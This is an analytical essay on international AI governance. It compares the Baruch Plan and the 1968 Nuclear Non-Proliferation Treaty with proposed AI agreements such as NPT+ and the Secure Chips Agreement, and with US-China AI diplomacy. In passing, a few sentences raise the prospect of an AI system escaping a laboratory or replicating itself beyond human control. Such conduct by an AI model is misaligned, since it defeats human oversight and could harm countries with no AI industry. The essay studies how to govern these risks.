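Poorer countries joined the Montreal Protocol partly because it gave them ten more years than industrial countries to phase out CFCs and, from 1991, a fund paid for by industrial countries to help them switch to substitutes. American export controls on AI chips include no comparable benefits for the countries they restrict. On their own, export controls are a suppliers' cartel, in which the sellers decide what to withhold. Governments can set up a cartel quickly because they don't need the buyers' consent, but they also get no promises from the buyers. A country that cannot buy the best chips has not agreed to stay out of frontier AI or to admit inspectors, and it breaks no commitment by making its own.

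Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without the bomb accepted inspections in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, argues that exclusive clubs such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group need a broader political agreement of this kind, and that limits on computing power should likewise come with a plan to share the benefits of AI.

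### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The first proposal for a nuclear bargain would have bound the great powers too. In March 1946 a group of American officials and advisers produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which rejected a ban policed by inspectors alone. According to *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024), the group thought national rivalries would defeat inspection and governments would argue endlessly about which nuclear work was acceptable. It proposed that an international authority own and run every dangerous operation, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Inspectors would not have to guess a government's intentions, because any government that mined uranium on its own would already be breaking the rules. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so no government could gain a monopoly by seizing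 the ones on its territory.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an amended version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a rule that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a breach. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would destroy all atomic bombs within three months and work out the controls afterwards.

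Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the Americans still had their weapons. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm without any way to check that nobody else was building a bomb. In the last week of December 1946, Soviet scientists started their first experimental reactor, and a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. Historians reviewed by Hatz also blame its failure on American secrecy, domestic politics and governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty. President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would never build a bomb, which made delay seem to carry little risk.

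An AI agreement could run into the same dispute over who goes first. If the United States asked China to open its data centres while American companies kept their lead, Chinese officials would object much as Gromyko did.

### How the 1968 treaty became possible

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with missiles, and neither could expect to change that by building more. Both also had reason to fear new nuclear states, especially after China's first test in 1964, so they had a common interest in a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They disagreed over an American plan to share control of nuclear-armed ships with NATO allies, including West Germany, but the United States had dropped it by the end of 1966. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts, which left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed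 on it.

Early drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons secured an article requiring negotiations on disarmament, but it set no deadline. The treaty would also last only 25 years initially, and its parties would then decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and states without nuclear weapons lost their best opportunity to demand more in return.

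The record on disarmament is mixed. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, but most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that nuclear-armed states are now investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. President Emmanuel Macron, for example, announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal.

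The 1968 treaty therefore required little of the states that already had the bomb. Emery‑Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers agreed to limit the development of a powerful military technology unless they had a substitute for it. The ban on biological weapons seems to fit this pattern, since British analysts at the time judged that such weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb. This should worry people whose main fear is losing control of AI, because they need the leading powers to restrain themselves.

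### Three designs for AI

Three designs for AI borrow from the treaty. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", described earlier, pairs shared benefits with the denial of inputs to outsiders.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues call their version "NPT+", which would limit the technology to a few great powers, set norms for how those powers use it, and compensate everyone else. The compensation could include access to the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model on its owner's servers without receiving a copy.

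Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Its members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states that met the standards of a new International AI Agency.

| | Nuclear treaty | Chips for Peace | NPT+ | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build | Five states that tested a bomb before 1967 | Regulated developers in member states | A few great powers | Regulated developers in any state that meets the standards |
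| Who is denied | All other parties | States outside the group | Everyone outside the club | States that do not meet the standards |
| What the denied receive | Peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament talks | A share in the benefits of AI | Economic compensation, perhaps API access | Chips, once they comply |
| Who inspects | The IAEA, mainly in states without weapons | Members regulate their own developers | Members track goods between states and avoid intrusive checks on one another | The International AI Agency |
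| What punishes a breach | Referral to the Security Council, loss of supplies | Loss of chips and other inputs | Export controls, loss of aid or protection | No new chips until the state complies |

NPT+ is closest to the nuclear treaty, because whether a country is allowed the technology depends on its power. Under Belfield's agreement, any country could qualify by regulating its developers and accepting inspection. This is fairer, but it might not keep the number of builders small. If fifty countries met the standards, all fifty could buy the chips, although few could afford a frontier training run.

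The designs also differ on China. Under NPT+, China would presumably be one of the powers with the right to build. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to the export controls and fears of espionage. He argues that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access, whereas the export controls cut it off entirely. That contrast has weakened since January 2026, when the United States began to consider H200 chip sales case by case.

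Emery‑Xu and colleagues see exempting great powers from intrusive inspection as an advantage, because those powers have never accepted it and cheating by other states would do less damage. The tenth country to get a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first. But they think NPT+ would be enough only if the temptation to take dangerous risks declines as AI improves, as the temptation to build more warheads eventually did. If it does not, the few remaining builders would keep taking chances until one of them caused a disaster. In that case, they consider inspecting everyone or creating an international monopoly like the one proposed in 1946. A monopoly would need less monitoring, but a state that gained control of it would have enormous power, so they suggest it could put its data centres where any major power could attack them.

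Withholding chips is a faster punishment than any in the nuclear treaty. It does not need a vote in the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still protects the five permanent members and their allies. But it works only on buyers. If an American company broke the rules and the US government protected it, no other country could directly cut off the company's supply of Nvidia chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could stop selling the machines and chips that Nvidia depends on, but both rely on American military support.

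### Private companies hold the technology

In 1968 the governments that negotiated the nuclear treaty controlled the weapons and the laboratories that designed them. Private companies own nearly all frontier AI models. A government that promised to share the benefits of AI would therefore have to buy access from these companies or order them to provide it.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues see an advantage in private ownership. States often break treaties without punishment, but a company has to obey the law wherever it does business, and even countries far behind in AI can fine Google billions of dollars. Governments might also accept inspections of companies that they would refuse for their own military laboratories. But Emery‑Xu and colleagues expect governments to take a larger role as the military value of AI becomes clearer. Governments also tend to exempt their own defence work from rules,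 as some do for biological research intended to develop countermeasures. An inspection system would probably be easier to start while companies still do most of the work, and it would need rules for work that moves into a military programme.

Companies can also weaken a treaty. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against adding inspections to the ban on biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. Suppliers want to sell to the countries that a treaty excludes, and governments find it harder to refuse permission as the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced a strict committee that had kept technology from communist countries with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. The American reversals over Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips suggest that commercial pressure can matter even while a government still regards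 the buyer as a rival.

### What the excluded countries would give up

Because AI has so many civilian uses, a country would give up far more by renouncing frontier AI than by renouncing nuclear weapons. Emery‑Xu and colleagues therefore ask whether people can benefit from AI without holding the technology or its riskiest inputs. They think an agreement to restrict the chips that make AI dangerous would be difficult or impossible if national economies depend on the same chips.

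Belfield answers that his agreement would cover fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips made. But most chips are cheap parts in cars and household appliances, and the excluded countries would want the few that the agreement covers. Belfield expects large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent restrictions if they lack effective rules for frontier AI.

API access would give excluded countries much of the benefit, but the owner of the model could cut them off at any time. Iran had a similar experience with nuclear fuel. In the 1970s it bought a stake in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, but the French and Iranian governments fell out after the 1979 revolution and Iran never received any enriched uranium. Iranian officials still cite this as a reason to enrich their own uranium.

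The IAEA later created a reserve for countries that lose their fuel supply for political reasons. Since 2019 it has stored 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fuel a large reactor. Donors provided about $150 million to set up the reserve and run it for twenty years. An AI treaty could similarly reserve computing capacity and a capable model outside the supplier countries. At the earlier example price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 10,000 chips would cost about $175 million a year. Those chips could run about 62,500 copies of a model at once, using the earlier illustrative figure of 50 copies per eight-chip server. That might keep a small country's essential services going during a dispute, but it would not replace the country's normal supply.

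Excluded countries also have an alternative to the bargain, because they can already download Chinese open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by several months. These models come without inspections or the risk that a foreign company will cut off access. As long as this continues, the club could offer only the latest few months of progress and the computing power to use it. The extra progress may not persuade a government to accept inspectors, but a guaranteed supply of chips might.

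None of the three designs contains a promise of disarmament, so the leading countries could keep their best models and build better ones. But Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement would have their members regulate their own frontier developers, which could matter more to excluded countries than a disarmament promise. An AI system that escaped from an American or Chinese laboratory could also harm countries with no AI industry, so those countries have a reason to ask for inspections of the leaders as well as compensation. Emery‑Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and Trager suggesting that formal guarantees to share the benefits could lead some weaker states to drop out of a race to build advanced AI, but they doubt that NPT+ could avoid dividing the world into classes of states.

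### Whether Washington and Beijing fear the same thing

Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues doubt the major powers can agree on a treaty until they share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like and see a benefit in restraining themselves.

The United States and China share some fears about AI. In September 2025 the Chinese authorities warned in an AI safety framework of easier access to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and of AI replicating itself beyond human control. R. David Edelman, an American who has spent seven years in unofficial talks on AI between the two countries, said on a Brookings podcast in July 2026 that anxiety about AI seems to unite them.

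A shared fear of AI does not remove the fear of falling behind. The United States still justifies its chip controls mainly by the danger of a stronger Chinese military. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI now plays a key role in war and cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. A government that believes this has a strong reason to keep developing AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that both countries' vulnerability to sabotage already gives them a common interest, but neither government has publicly accepted this.

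The superpowers of 1968 agreed that other countries should not have the bomb. A similar deal today would aim to keep the most dangerous AI from terrorist groups and smaller states. China would have to stop its companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models. This is conceivable, because the 2025 framework warned that open models make misuse easier. The United States would have to accept China as one of the countries entitled to build frontier AI. It made a similar concession in the 1968 treaty, which recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state, although American officials had considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. China denounced the treaty as an attempt by the superpowers to keep their monopoly, and did not join until 1992.

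### Diplomacy by December 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS (2026) reports that China raised AI when Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, but that no further discussions had followed by early May 2026. Later that month, the two leaders agreed in Beijing to begin a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS.

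When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on a further exchange by November. The American account called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese account called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) described arrangements with no verification or enforcement.

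Some experts think the US-China dialogue should not aim for a treaty. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that each side explain how it identifies and reduces particular risks, update the other regularly and perhaps make contact immediately if something urgent happens. Informal understandings might follow. Even this modest programme needs officials to carry it out, and the Asia Society warns that neither government has enough administrative capacity.

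Shortly before the September summit, two participants in an unofficial dialogue published more specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same words for different practices. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* notes that an AI malfunction could leave one government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it.

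These proposals resemble Cold War crisis management rather than nonproliferation. They would restrict what two military powers do with AI, but they do not address who may build it, what other countries would receive or who would inspect the builders. That might make them easier to agree on. Perry World House thinks cooperation may have better prospects where AI and nuclear weapons meet than elsewhere in either field, and has started a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington might accept. It considers a return to the treaties of the superpower era unlikely, now that three major nuclear powers have unresolved disputes in several regions.

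Other efforts in September were also voluntary. Twenty countries and the European Union issued a joint statement on AI, which can show how many governments are concerned but does not oblige anyone to admit inspectors. Six American companies signed the White House accord. They could be among the first companies inspected under a treaty, but foreign governments have no role in the accord and no right to check compliance.

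The Soviet Union and the United States set up their hotline in June 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. They signed the nonproliferation treaty five years later, by which time they agreed on which countries should not have the bomb. An AI incident channel between the United States and China could be useful in an emergency even if they never reach that kind of agreement, because neither would have to accept limits on its own models to use it.
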